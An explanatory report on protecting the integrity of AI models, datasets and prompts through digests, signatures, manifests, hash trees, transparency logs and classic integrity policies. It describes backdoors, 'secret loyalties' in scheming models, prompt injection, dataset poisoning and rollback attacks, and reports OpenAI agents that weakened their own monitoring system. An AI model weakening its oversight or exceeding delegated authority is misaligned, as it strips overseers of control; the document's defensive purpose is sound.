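# Integrity of AI systems: protecting stored and transferred information, detecting violations, and agreeing the response in advance

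## What integrity means for an AI system, and what counts as a violation

Information security has three classic aims: confidentiality, availability and integrity. Confidentiality means keeping information from people who should not see it. For an AI system, this is mostly about preventing theft of the weights, the numbers a model learned in training, which determine its behaviour. Availability means preventing outages, so that systems work when their users need them. Integrity means that information and systems change only in authorised ways that someone can check. For an AI system, this means that the model in use is the one its developer trained, tested and released, and that it works under the instructions its operator approved.

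A change to a protected item is an integrity violation if no one with the authority to approve it has done so, whether the change was malicious or accidental. People who agree on this definition can still disagree about a particular case, usually because they disagree about who had the authority.

A model file is only one of the items that need protection. The others sit around it, and an attacker who cannot reach the weights may find them easier to change:

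- the weights themselves, which a developer alters during training and then freezes for release;
- training data, including the example answers and human ratings that developers use after the main training run;
- the code that trains, loads and runs the model, much of it written by outsiders;
- system prompts, the standing instructions that an operator places ahead of every conversation and that users usually never see;
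- tool descriptions, short texts that tell a model what an outside program such as a calendar or a payment service does and how to call it;
- the memory of an agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps), meaning the notes it keeps from one session to the next;
- messages between users, agents and model providers;
- logs, which matter because anyone who can edit them can hide a change to everything else.

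Some of these items, such as released weights, should stay identical to the last bit until the next release, so a reviewer can approve the exact bytes. The standard cryptographic tools suit these items. Others, such as an agent's memory and a server's logs, change all day by design, so the owner can only approve a way of writing to them.

### Three tools and what each one proves

A cryptographic hash function H turns a file A of any length into a short string of fixed length, the digest:

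d = H(A)

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 256-bit digest d = H(A) whether A is a one-line prompt or a terabyte of weights. Changing one bit of A changes about half the bits of d, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same digest. A recipient can therefore check a copy A′ by computing d′ = H(A′). If d′ ≠ d, the copy differs from A, and if they match, it is for all practical purposes the same file.

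The comparison is only as good as the recipient's copy of d. Dhekne (2026), in *Modelstamp*, describes a software library that checks saved models before a program loads them, and points out that an attacker who can replace both a file and the unprotected digest stored beside it leaves behind a pair that matches perfectly. One remedy is a message authentication code. The sender and the recipient share a secret key K, and the sender computes a tag over the message M, which might be the digest together with a file name and a version number:

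t = HMAC_K(M)

The recipient repeats the calculation with the same key, K. An attacker without K cannot produce a valid tag for an altered message, but every holder of K can, so the tag cannot prove to anyone else which holder made it. If a developer and its customer share a key and later disagree over a harmful file with a valid tag, each can truthfully say that the other could have tagged it.

A digital signature removes that ambiguity by splitting the key in two. The publisher keeps a private key sk and gives everyone the matching public key pk:

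σ = Sign_sk(H(A))

Verify_pk(H(A), σ) = true or false

Only the holder of the secret key sk can make the signature σ, and anyone with the public key pk can check it. A valid signature links the file to a key but not to a company, so someone trustworthy has to vouch that pk belongs to the named publisher. Anyone who steals sk can also sign any file with it.

| Tool | Who can produce it | Who can check it | What a successful check shows |
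|---|---|---|---|
| Digest | Anyone | Anyone with a trustworthy copy of d | These are the same bytes |
| Authentication code | Any holder of the shared key | Any holder of the shared key | Some holder of that key approved these bytes |
| Digital signature | The holder of the private key | Anyone with the public key | The publisher behind that key approved these bytes |

Dhekne tested the limits of such guarantees by running the library through eight controlled scenarios. In each, it behaved as its design predicted, which included accepting some attacks. It accepted a forgery made with the shared key, and a replay, in which the attacker puts back an older file together with its old, once valid evidence. Signatures have the same weakness, because an outdated model with a known flaw still carries its publisher's genuine signature. To detect replays, the checker needs a separate way to tell whether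 a file is current, such as a counter that only goes up, a timestamp from a trusted authority or a public log of releases.

A successful check also doesn't show that the file was good to begin with. A model that was malicious when its owner first recorded the digest will pass every later comparison. A file can also stay identical while the software around it changes, which may alter how the model behaves. Dhekne's library therefore also records the versions of relevant software packages, and in 14 controlled scenarios it distinguished changes in those packages from changes in unrelated ones. It reports a changed version as a difference to investigate, because many version changes don't affect the model.

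The checks take little time. Dhekne measured a median of 0.032 seconds for a 10-mebibyte file and 3.334 seconds for a 1-gibibyte file, or a little over 300 mebibytes a second. At that rate, checking a 140-gigabyte file, roughly the size of a model with 70 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each, would take about seven minutes. Compute time is therefore a weak reason for not checking a model before loading it.

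### From unaltered data to accurate data

A matching digest shows that data have not changed, but many people use "integrity" to mean more than that. *The Age of Integrity*, an essay by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier on his blog Schneier on Security, separates a narrow meaning from a broad one. In the narrow sense, data have integrity if nobody has tampered with them in storage or in transit. The broad sense requires data to be correct and accurate from collection, through every use and transformation, to deletion, so honest mistakes can also violate it. Schneier supports the broad meaning by comparing integrity with privacy. A website that leaves personal data exposed has committed a privacy breach even if nobody looked, and a system that fails to guarantee the accuracy of its data has likewise committed an integrity breach even if nobody deliberately manipulated them. Taken literally,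 this would put a company in breach if it stored its models with no way to notice a change, even if no file had changed.

Schneier on Security's *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity* uses the broad meaning of integrity. It distinguishes the integrity of inputs, processing and storage, and adds "contextual" integrity, which means that information flows only where people in that setting would expect. Six of the ten past failures it lists had no attacker. The Mars Climate Orbiter, for example, burned up in 1999 because Lockheed Martin's software calculated thrust in pound-seconds and NASA's expected newton-seconds. In 2024 a faulty update released by the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The list also includes the image generator Midjourney, which drew chief executives as white men regardless of the prompt.

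The broad meaning of integrity better describes what a hospital or a bank wants from its data, but it is hard to use as a test for violations because the person applying it has to know the truth. Comparing two digests takes minutes and gives a yes or a no, whereas experts can take months to decide whether a training set is accurate, and may never agree on contested subjects. Also, if a biased picture is an integrity violation, then so is almost any defect in a model, and a supplier who had promised to report every violation would have to report constantly.

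The narrow meaning of integrity, by contrast, excludes too much. A bad dataset keeps its integrity if the right person approves it, and so does a model whose training data somebody poisoned before anyone signed the model. Kenneth Biba accepted this openly in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force and one of the founding studies of the subject. He began with the everyday sense of the word, in which a person has integrity if they behave consistently with some standard, whether or not the standard is good. On this view, a computer subsystem has integrity if its users can trust it to "adhere to a well-defined code of behavior". Somebody outside the system must first determine that the behaviour is right. Integrity then preserves that judgement, so its value depends on how sound the judgement was.

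This view is practical because an evaluator only has to judge once whether a model is fit for release. After that, a routine check that takes much less work can confirm that the released model is still the one the evaluator judged. If the evaluator wrongly approved the model, the routine check will still pass as long as the model hasn't changed.

### A definition written for AI: sabotage and subversion

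*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report with recommendations for the US government, defines integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications that could compromise" a system's outputs or behaviour. This definition is close to the narrow one but differs in two ways.

The word "secret" matters in a definition of integrity violations because the threat may come from senior leaders. They often have the power to override security controls, can justify unusual access as a business need, and may influence the reviews that would catch them. Suppose a chief executive orders engineers to train a hidden loyalty to himself into the company's model. Under the company's rules, he may well be the person who approves changes to models, so a definition based only on authorisation might not cover this one. The change would still be hidden from the board, the customers and the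 public, so a definition that includes secrecy would cover it.

The definition also differs in requiring that the change could compromise behaviour. Correcting a typing error in a code comment falls outside it, even if the programmer skipped the review. This requirement is sensible for a report about national security, but less convenient for someone monitoring alarms, who knows that a file has changed long before knowing whether the change could do so.

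Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks by their effect. In model sabotage the attacker makes a model worse: less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run. In model subversion the attacker makes the model work for him. They distinguish three grades of subversion:

- systematic ideological bias, such as a consistent slant towards one government;
- basic backdoors, hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular input, the trigger phrase, appears;
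- sophisticated secret loyalties, where a model schemes for the attacker across many situations without needing a trigger.

The division is useful because an attack's effect largely determines how a defender could find it. Benchmarks and performance monitoring reveal sabotage. Evaluators can find a constant slant by asking enough political questions, although people will dispute what counts as neutral. A backdoor can go undetected in every test that doesn't contain the trigger. Secret loyalties would be the hardest to find, since a scheming model would try to look normal, and Banerjee and Aarne rank them as the most severe long-term threat. They judged that the models they knew could not yet scheme in this way, but that models might soon be able to.

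Their analysis excludes accidents, since sabotage and subversion both need an attacker. It also excludes attacks that plant bugs in training infrastructure to slow a developer down, though they call such attacks quite plausible, and it covers only the most advanced models. They give direct tampering with weights low priority because it leaves traces. Weights that an attacker has set to zero are easy to see, and random noise raises the model's error compared with the values that developers log at each saved checkpoint. This is true of crude damage, but a small, targeted edit that barely changes the average error would probably leave neither trace, and a digest comparison would still reveal it. They do recommend digests and signed checkpoints against a different threat, in which an attacker trains a bad model elsewhere and replaces the good one with it.

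These works use different vocabulary, which can easily mislead readers. Biba's MITRE report uses "sabotage" for every improper modification, so the term covers a planted backdoor, which is "subversion" in Banerjee and Aarne's terms.

### Biba's rules: trust flows downwards

A system also needs a rule that decides, at the moment somebody tries to change something, whether to let the change through. Biba gave every active element of a computer system (a "subject", such as a running program) and every passive one (an "object", such as a file) an integrity level, written il. The level of an object reflects how much damage an unauthorised modification of it could do. The level of a subject reflects how far its owners trust it. His strict integrity policy has three rules:

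- a subject s may read an object o only if il(s) ≤ il(o);
- a subject s may modify an object o only if il(o) ≤ il(s);
- a subject s₁ may call on another subject s₂ only if il(s₂) ≤ il(s₁).

The modification rule stops a low-integrity program from writing to a high-integrity file. The reading rule stops a high-integrity program from taking in unreliable material and then using its full privileges to spread the damage. Together, the rules prevent information from a less trusted source from reaching a more trusted item. If information passes from object o₁ through subject s₁ into object o₂, then il(s₁) ≤ il(o₁) because s₁ read o₁, and il(o₂) ≤ il(s₁) because s₁ wrote to o₂. Hence il(o₂) ≤ il(o₁), and the same reasoning applies along a chain of any length.

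Biba kept integrity levels separate from secrecy levels because data that isn't secret may still need protection from changes. His example is a database of interstate transport routes. Many programs need to read it, so it cannot be secret, but military logistics would depend on it in a national emergency, so hardly anyone should be able to change it. Openly published model weights are in the same position. Anyone may download them, but a great deal may depend on nobody altering the published copy.

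Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the public web, to which anybody can contribute. Under the strict policy's reading rule, a training program that reads this text can have no higher integrity level than the text. Under the modification rule, neither can the weights it writes. A model trained on the open web therefore can't rise above the web's integrity level, however careful its developer is afterwards. That seems too harsh as a rule for practice, but the weakness does enter through the training text.

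The policy is also strict about agents. An agent that reads a stranger's web page and then updates a customer's payment records carries information from a low level to a high one, and the strict rules would refuse it the page. Biba worked out two softer policies. Under the low-water mark policy the subject may read anything, but its own level drops to that of the worst thing it has read:

il′(s) = min(il(s), il(o))

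An agent that opened the web page would lose the right to modify the payment records. Biba found that this policy had "rather disagreeable behavior", because a program's integrity level can only fall, and the program can lock itself out of files it needs until somebody restarts it. If a user starts a new agent for each task, restarting is easy, so the objection matters less than it did in 1977.

The ring policy keeps all integrity levels fixed and lets subjects read anything, blocking them only from directly modifying anything at a higher level. The program must therefore check what it reads. An agent with broad read and write rights works this way by default, but models are bad at this kind of checking. Schneier on Security classifies prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, as an integrity violation because the model cannot tell legitimate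 data from malicious commands.

Biba also sketched a variant that forbids nothing but keeps a running "corruption level" for each item, the lowest integrity level of any information that could have gone into it. Such a record of the worst source is useful for a dataset assembled from thousands of sources, where preventing improper changes may not be possible, although Biba considered merely revealing them a poor substitute for prevention. Modern engineers would call this record part of provenance, the record of where an artefact (any stored item the system depends on) came from and what was done to it.

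### Clark and Wilson's rules: approved procedures and separate hands

Ten years after Biba's report, David Clark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that research on data security had served the defence establishment and so had favoured confidentiality over the integrity that businesses needed. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* records their argument and the policy they proposed, which rested on separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail. Banerjee and Aarne make much the same complaint about AI almost forty years later. They write that market pressure addresses availability and that work on securing weights against theft has begun to address confidentiality, but that integrity has no comparable framework.

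The Clark–Wilson model borrows from bookkeeping. A clerk does not simply overwrite a balance. He enters a transaction of an approved type, the type guarantees that the books still balance afterwards, and somebody else audits. In the model's terms, the protected items are constrained data items, and only certified programs, called transformation procedures, may change them. The rules come in two groups. People have to certify that:

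- the verification procedures really do establish whether the protected items are valid;
- each transformation procedure takes the items from one valid state to another;
- the permissions keep duties separate;
- each procedure logs enough for somebody to reconstruct what it did;
- a procedure that accepts outside input either turns it into a valid item or rejects it.

The computer has to enforce the rest. It lets only certified procedures operate on the protected items. It keeps a list of permitted combinations of user, procedure and item, and authenticates each user. Only the person who certified a procedure may change the list for that procedure, and that person may not run the procedure.

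Unlike Biba's strict policy, the rule about outside input allows low-integrity data to be raised to a higher integrity level. Web text can become approved training data if it passes through a certified filter, so the integrity of that data depends on how good the filter is. AI developers try to do roughly this. But certification requires the filter to handle every possible input safely, and nobody can yet guarantee that for a filter of natural language.

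Clark and Wilson's approach also suits items that change constantly, such as an agent's memory. Because nobody can approve the memory's future contents in advance, a reviewer can instead approve the one program that may write to it, require that program to log each entry, and make someone else responsible for changing the program.

### Hard cases

The first case is a random memory fault, in which a stray particle or a failing chip flips one bit in a weight of a model loaded on a server. Nobody intended or approved the change, so it is a violation, though one without a culprit. The broad definition clearly includes it, and Schneier on Security counts the detection of disk errors and dropped network packets among the integrity measures that computers already have. Banerjee and Aarne's wording might include it, but it fits neither of their categories, sabotage and subversion. Biba's three rules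 do not apply, because a particle is not a subject with an integrity level.

The effect of such a fault depends on which bit flips. In a common 16-bit number format, a weight of 0.5 becomes about 0.504 if the lowest bit flips, and about 1.7 × 10³⁸ if the top bit of the exponent does. A digest of the altered weights would change completely in either case, so it shows that something changed but not how much the change matters. A digest of the file on disk would not change at all, because the fault is in the server's memory. The word "violation" covers both accidental changes, such as those caused by a stray particle, and deliberate ones, such as those made by a spy, because the operator who gets the alarm usually cannot tell which kind occurred and has to protect the system before finding out.

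Someone with access to an AI system can also violate its integrity by changing it without approval. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody edited the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Grok then began answering questions on unrelated subjects with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI's statement, which appears in full in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, called the edit an "unauthorized modification" that broke internal policies and circumvented the existing review process for prompt changes. The company promised to publish its system prompts, add checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. It named nobody and gave no technical detail. The Star's *Elon Musk's AI company says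 Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's racial politics was 'unauthorised'* (2025) reports that an employee made the change, and that xAI had also blamed its staff in February, when Grok had instructions to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump.

By xAI's account, the prompt edit was a plain violation, but the two classic models would have treated it differently. Biba's rules would probably have allowed it, because a trusted employee has a high level and may write to important files. Clark and Wilson's rules would have stopped it, because one person both wrote the change and deployed it. If every engineer on the team held the same key, the editor could have produced a valid authentication code for the new prompt. A signature would have helped only if the signing key belonged to a reviewer and the server refused unsigned prompts.

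However, this account comes entirely from the company. Whether the edit was a violation depends on whether anyone with authority had approved it, and outsiders could not check. xAI's promise to publish its prompts only partly solved this problem, as became clear within two months. After Grok produced antisemitic replies in July 2025, xAI blamed a passage in the system prompt, but the programmer Simon Willison noticed that the passage was missing from the published history of prompts. The company was updating the public copy by hand. Readers of a published prompt therefore still need other evidence that it is the one actually running.

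Even so, most of xAI's competitors published less. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as offering no transparency on the system prompts of their frontier systems. Anthropic published prompts and had promised to log changes to them, but the public versions reportedly left out the tool descriptions, which can steer a model as much as the rest of the prompt can.

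An AI agent can also exceed the authority delegated to it. Permission that only the agent infers from its instructions does not count as approval. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents working on internal coding tasks had interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken the system monitoring them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

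The supplier's unannounced update is the hardest of these cases. Suppose a company builds a service on a model that it rents over the internet, tests it and puts it into use. The supplier then replaces the model with a newer version under the same name. The supplier authorised the change and followed all its procedures, and the new version may well be better. But the customer did not approve the change, now relies on a system that differs from the one it tested, and may have no way of noticing.

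The narrow definition can't be applied to an unannounced update until someone specifies whose authority counts. Under the broad one, integrity depends on whether the outputs are accurate, and the update may have improved them. Banerjee and Aarne's word "secret" seems to fit, although they had attackers in mind and describe nothing like a routine upgrade. The most useful wording for the customer is in Schneier on Security's essay on agents, which requires that nobody modify data without authorization and that all transformations be verifiable. An unannounced update can meet the first requirement but fail the second, because the customer has no record to check it against.

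The supplier seems to have committed no violation if it alone has the authority to change the model, but to have committed one if it had agreed to keep a particular version in place or to ask first. The same replacement can therefore be a violation for one customer and ordinary maintenance for another, depending on what each contract says about versions and notice.

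## Making changes to stored models and datasets visible

A customer who downloads a model, unlike one who rents it over the internet, can compare its files with the ones the publisher released. The comparison needs a manifest, a signed list of the files in a release with their digests. A manifest can't stop an intruder from changing a file, but it makes the release tamper-evident, meaning that anyone who checks will notice the change.

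The best-known format for such manifests is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that OMS covers weights, configuration files, tokenizers (which cut text into the pieces a model reads) and datasets as a single unit. A publisher can sign with its own key, with a company certificate, or through Sigstore, a service that lets people sign with an existing login.

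### Signing a release and checking it

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, recommends one signature for the whole release. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) gives two reasons: separately signed files can drift apart, and users would have to fetch and check many signatures. An attacker could, for example, combine new weights with an old configuration file, and each signature would still be valid. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) documents free software that signs and checks a release in five steps:

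1. Digest each file. The publisher's software computes dᵢ = H(Aᵢ) for every file Aᵢ. It can work on several files at once and can split a very large file into portions.
2. Build the manifest. The software lists each file's path pᵢ with its digest, M = {(p₁, d₁), …, (pₙ, dₙ)}, in a fixed order and layout, so that any two programs produce the same bytes.
3. Sign the manifest. The publisher computes σ = Sign_sk(H(M)) and stores it in a separate file, which leaves the model files untouched.
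4. Record the signature. With Sigstore, the software also enters the signing event in a public append-only log, from which nobody should be able to remove anything.
5. Verify before loading. The recipient's software checks that σ comes from the expected publisher and that the log contains it. It then digests the files on disk again and compares the results with the manifest. If one digest differs, it should refuse to load the model.

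Sigstore replaces the stored key in step 3 with a login through Google, GitHub or Microsoft. After the signer logs in, the software creates a key pair for that one signature. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the public key to the signer's account and expires within minutes, and the software discards the private key. The certificate has usually expired by the time anybody checks it, so the recipient relies on the log's record of when the files were signed. The recipient also has to know which account to expect, because anyone can sign altered files with their own account, and a program that accepts every valid signature will accept them.

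CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and its publication. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, however, the company signs its models just before publishing them, so the signature can't show that nobody changed them earlier. CoSAI also recommends checking the signature as late as possible, ideally just before the model goes from disk into memory.

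The manifest must also list everything that affects behaviour. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates and metadata around a model, which publishers often leave unsigned or edit after signing. The attack fails if the publisher signs the whole release and the user verifies all of it when running the model. Added files need the same attention as altered ones. NVIDIA also uses the OMS format for agent skills, which are packages that give an agent new abilities, and its *Signing Agent Skills* tells users that a strict check should fail if somebody has added an unsigned file to the folder. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that a signature on the original weights does not cover a quantised copy.

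### Who signs and who checks

Before OMS existed, hardly anyone signed models. Schorlemmer, Abu Ishgair and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, measured signing in three software registries and on Hugging Face, a large public site for sharing models. Their figures for 2023 were:

| Registry | Policy or tools | Share signed | Share of signatures that were valid |
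|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java packages) | Signing mandatory | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub (packaged applications) | Dedicated signing tool | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI (Python packages) | Signing discouraged, then removed in May | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face (models) | No position | 0.1% | 23.9% |

On Hugging Face, the unit measured was a commit, which is a single recorded change to a model's files. Of 2.02 million commits, about 1,240 had signatures, and 296 of those were valid. Every signature on Docker Hub was valid, partly because its tool blocks uploads of bad signatures.

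Schorlemmer and colleagues found that registry policy was associated with how often people signed, and good tools with how well they signed. Famous attacks and new government standards had no measurable effect. The study compared different communities, so it can't prove cause, but the gap between signing rates of 97.1% and 1.0% is hard to explain without Maven's rule requiring signatures. If model hubs want signatures, they will probably have to require them or create them automatically.

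NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore, although IBM's *Signature verification* still calls the feature experimental. OpenSSF has described a prototype in which a model hub signs each model during upload, using the uploader's identity on the hub, and then displays a "signed" status. This would solve most of the usability problem but would require more trust in the hub. If the hub's staff or an intruder changed a file before the hub signed it, the signature would cover the changed file.

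Nobody seems to have published a count of how many people verify model signatures. The closest evidence concerns AI assistants that install ordinary software. In *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, Shan (2026) gave three models modified copies of six research projects and asked them to install the software. Some copies had valid signatures or other evidence of origin, some had signatures from the wrong issuer, and some had nothing. The assistants opened such evidence before installing in 9 of 1,920 trials and never ran a verification command. Requiring approval before each command made no difference. In a smaller supplementary test of stronger models, the most capable one, which cost about a dollar per trial, also verified nothing.

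People may be more careful than these assistants, and someone downloading a model for a bank probably is. But the default settings don't help them. NVIDIA's software for running models compares checksums automatically, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes the signature check as a separate procedure that users must run themselves. Shan concludes that verification has to be part of the program that runs the assistant. By the same reasoning, model loaders could refuse unsigned files unless the user overrides the refusal.

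### Hash trees

A single digest of a large file has a drawback: to check any part of the file, the recipient has to read all of it. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, removes this drawback. The publisher cuts the file into pieces, digests each one, joins the digests in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one digest, the root, remains. With four pieces, and with ‖ meaning that one string follows another:

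d₁₂ = H(d₁ ‖ d₂)

d₃₄ = H(d₃ ‖ d₄)

root = H(d₁₂ ‖ d₃₄)

Suppose a user has a trustworthy copy of the root and wants to check piece 3. The server sends the piece with d₄ and d₁₂. The user hashes the piece to get d₃, hashes d₃ ‖ d₄ to get d₃₄, hashes d₁₂ ‖ d₃₄, and compares the result with the root. The user doesn't need to trust the server, because the server could not find false values that lead to the same root without breaking the hash function.

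A 140-gigabyte model split into 4-megabyte pieces has 140,000 / 4 = 35,000 pieces. Each level of the hash tree halves the number of digests, so the tree has 16 levels above the pieces, since 35,000 is between 2¹⁵ = 32,768 and 2¹⁶ = 65,536. Checking one piece therefore takes at most 16 digests of 32 bytes each, or 512 bytes.

A plain list of all 35,000 digests would be only 1.12 megabytes, so for a model that someone downloads once and checks in full, a list works almost as well as a tree. The tree is more useful when there are billions of pieces or when the contents change. If the publisher replaces one piece of the 140-gigabyte model, its software computes 17 new digests (one for the piece and 16 on the way up to the root) and doesn't have to read the other 34,999 pieces.

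### Public logs and two-faced operators

Publishers can use Sigstore's log to find signatures they did not make. If an attacker signs a model in a publisher's name, the signature will pass a check against the log only if it has an entry there, which the publisher can see. Sigstore therefore advises signers to monitor the log for their own identity. This works only if the log's operator cannot remove or hide entries without being detected.

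Transparency logs use a hash tree whose pieces are the log entries. An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree, using the same calculation as for a piece of a model. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025), a study of how developers use Sigstore, reports that Sigstore recorded 46 million signatures within 13 months of its public release in 2021. An inclusion proof in a tree of that size needs 26 digests, or 832 bytes.

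A consistency proof shows that a later version of the log still contains everything in an earlier one. Suppose the log had four entries when a customer last looked, with root r₄ = H(d₁₂ ‖ d₃₄), and now has six. The new root should be:

r₆ = H(r₄ ‖ d₅₆), where d₅₆ = H(d₅ ‖ d₆)

The operator sends d₅₆, and the customer computes H(r₄ ‖ d₅₆) and compares it with r₆. If the operator had deleted or altered one of the first four entries, the left half of the new tree would no longer have the root r₄, and the operator could not find a value of d₅₆ that made the result match r₆. Logs of other sizes may need more digests, but the number grows only logarithmically with the number of entries.

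A dishonest operator could still keep two versions of the log. Suppose an attacker signs a harmful model in a publisher's name and the operator cooperates. The operator shows customers a history that contains the signature, so their inclusion proofs succeed, but shows the publisher a history without it. Each history is consistent with its own past, so neither the customers nor the publisher can detect the deception on their own.

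The customer and the publisher can detect the deception by comparing roots. The operator signs every root it issues, so two different signed roots for the same number of entries prove misconduct to anyone who sees them. If the two roots cover different numbers of entries, the customer and the publisher can ask for a consistency proof between them, which the operator won't be able to produce. Somebody has to make the comparison, so independent witnesses can countersign each root after checking that it extends the last one they saw. Customers can then refuse any root without enough countersignatures, which forces a dishonest operator to deceive or recruit the witnesses too.

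### Checking large artefacts quickly

At the speed Dhekne measured, checking a 140-gigabyte model takes about seven minutes, which is acceptable once a month but inconvenient for an operator who starts new servers all day. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) moves the check to the graphics processor (GPU) that will run the model. It divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes thousands of blocks at once and combines the results in a hash tree. Because it checks the copy already in GPU memory, an attacker can't exploit the interval between checking a file on disk and loading it.

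Weights are scattered across GPU memory, and copying them into one continuous block first would double the memory needed. The fastest version of Sentry avoids this by reading each block in place. For GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion parameters and takes up 8.6 gigabytes, it needed only 54 extra megabytes. It ran 11 to 269 times as fast as conventional hashing on the CPU. The gain was smallest with SHA-256, for which modern CPUs have special instructions, and largest with SHA-3 on GPT2-XL.

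Gan and Ghodsi report these results as speedups, but their figures allow a rough estimate of throughput. Conventional hashing of GPT2-XL took up to 26 seconds, or about 0.33 gigabytes a second. If this slowest time was for SHA-3, the GPU took about a tenth of a second, or close to 90 gigabytes a second. At that rate, hashing the weights of a 140-gigabyte model spread over several GPUs would take less than two seconds, far less time than reading them from disk.

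The comparison somewhat overstates the GPU's advantage, because the conventional method hashed the data in sequence on a 64-core processor, and a hash tree could have used those cores in parallel too. The largest model in the test was also small by current standards. A tree over weights in memory produces a different digest from an ordinary hash of the file, so a publisher would also have to sign the tree's root before customers could use the faster check. Still, even a tenth of the estimated speed would make it practical to check a model every time a server loads it.

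### What the security agencies ask for

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance for organisations that use AI. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) recommends practices rather than imposing duties. For data in storage and in transit, the agencies ask organisations to:

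- compare cryptographic hashes to detect changes during storage or transport;
- sign the original version of a dataset, and have whoever revises it sign the revision, with quantum-resistant signatures;
- record provenance in a signed, append-only database, and store each lasting change, such as a cropped image, as a new entry;
- verify the database's certificate at the start of a training run, and if the check fails, abort the run and audit the whole database;
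- encrypt the data, for which the agencies recommend AES-256 or, in transit, post-quantum methods as well.

The agencies apply the signing advice to fine-tuning data and human ratings as well as to the main training data. This is sensible because fine-tuning and ratings datasets are much smaller, so a few altered records can matter more.

The agencies also describe an attack that hashes can stop. Some large image datasets, such as LAION-2B, are lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the images separately. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and put different images at the old addresses. The agencies estimate that gaining control of enough of a dataset to poison it often costs about $1,000, and in one case as little as $60. They recommend that the curator publish a hash of each item and that users discard any download that doesn't match.

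The digests for two billion images would take up 64 gigabytes, which is small compared with the images. A bigger problem is that the check throws out harmless images along with poisoned ones if a website has changed their bytes by compressing them again or adding a watermark. The remedy doesn't work for text that a developer collects straight from the web, because no curator has approved an original version to compare it with.

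### Where a valid check misleads

A checksum listed next to a download link has the weakness Dhekne pointed out, since an intruder who controls the site can replace both the file and the checksum. Signatures can have the same weakness. Under NVIDIA's instructions, the user fetches the model, its signature and the certificate for checking it from NVIDIA's NGC service. Somebody who controlled that service could replace all three, and the check would still succeed. The check would fail for a user who had saved the genuine certificate earlier or obtained it by another route, so an organisation should obtain the certificate once, confirm it independently, and build it into its loading software.

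A stolen signing key causes a different problem, because signatures forged with it are mathematically valid. CoSAI calls short-lived certificates, such as Sigstore's, an emerging standard, but its recommended OMS format also accepts long-lived keys. A thief who steals a Sigstore key a day after signing gains nothing, because the certificate has expired. But a thief who takes over the publisher's login can still sign, and the log helps only if the publisher notices the entry. With a long-lived key, the publisher has to revoke the key and tell customers which earlier signatures to trust. A log with reliable times lets customers keep trusting signatures made before the theft and reject later ones.

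Long-lived keys also fail in more ordinary ways. Schorlemmer and colleagues found that problems with public keys, mostly expired or missing ones, explained over 99% of the invalid signatures on Maven Central in 2023. Among packages whose keys eventually expired, 16.8% had signatures made after the expiry date. Users who often see such harmless failures learn to ignore them.

In the attack on the software company SolarWinds, discovered in 2020, intruders altered the product while the company was building it, and SolarWinds then signed the altered version. CoSAI cites the attack as an example of a leaked key, but it was more serious than that, and short-lived certificates would not have prevented it. A signed record of how SolarWinds built the release might have, unless the intruders also controlled the system that wrote the record.

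CoSAI writes that signing completely eliminates the risk that a malicious distributor alters a model. That may be true, but the distributor can still carry out a rollback by supplying an outdated release with its genuine signature. An inclusion proof doesn't prevent this, because the old signature is in the log.

The publisher can counter rollback with a second signed statement that gives the current version and its digest and expires after a short period, such as a day. The customer's software records the highest version it has accepted and rejects anything lower. If an attacker blocks new statements, the last one expires and the customer sees an error. The publisher must therefore keep a signing key available every day, and operators need an authorised exception for deliberately returning to an older model when the new one is faulty.

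Data that change often put the most strain on this approach. If a company adds customer corrections to a dataset every hour, no reviewer can approve and sign each version. A hash tree makes updating the digest cheap. Sentry uses another method, a lattice hash, which adds up the hashes of all the records:

L(S) = Σ h(x) mod q, over all records x in the dataset S

To add a record, the software adds its hash to the total, and to delete one it subtracts the hash. The order of the records doesn't affect the total, so Sentry can check a dataset while the training program reads it in shuffled batches. In Gan and Ghodsi's tests with small batches of images, checking took 13% of the data-processing time, compared with 41% for the conventional method.

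The method has two weaknesses. The program can check the total only after reading the whole dataset, so the model may already have trained on a poisoned record when the check fails. The developer then has to go back to an earlier checkpoint. Sums are also easier to forge than ordinary hashes, because an attacker who controls many records can search for changes that cancel out. Designers usually compensate by using digests of about two kilobytes, and Sentry's 64-byte digests look too short to stop a determined attacker.

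Neither method determines who may approve a change. If a program automatically signs every hourly update, the signature shows that the program wrote the update, but an intruder who can send records to the program can get those signed too.

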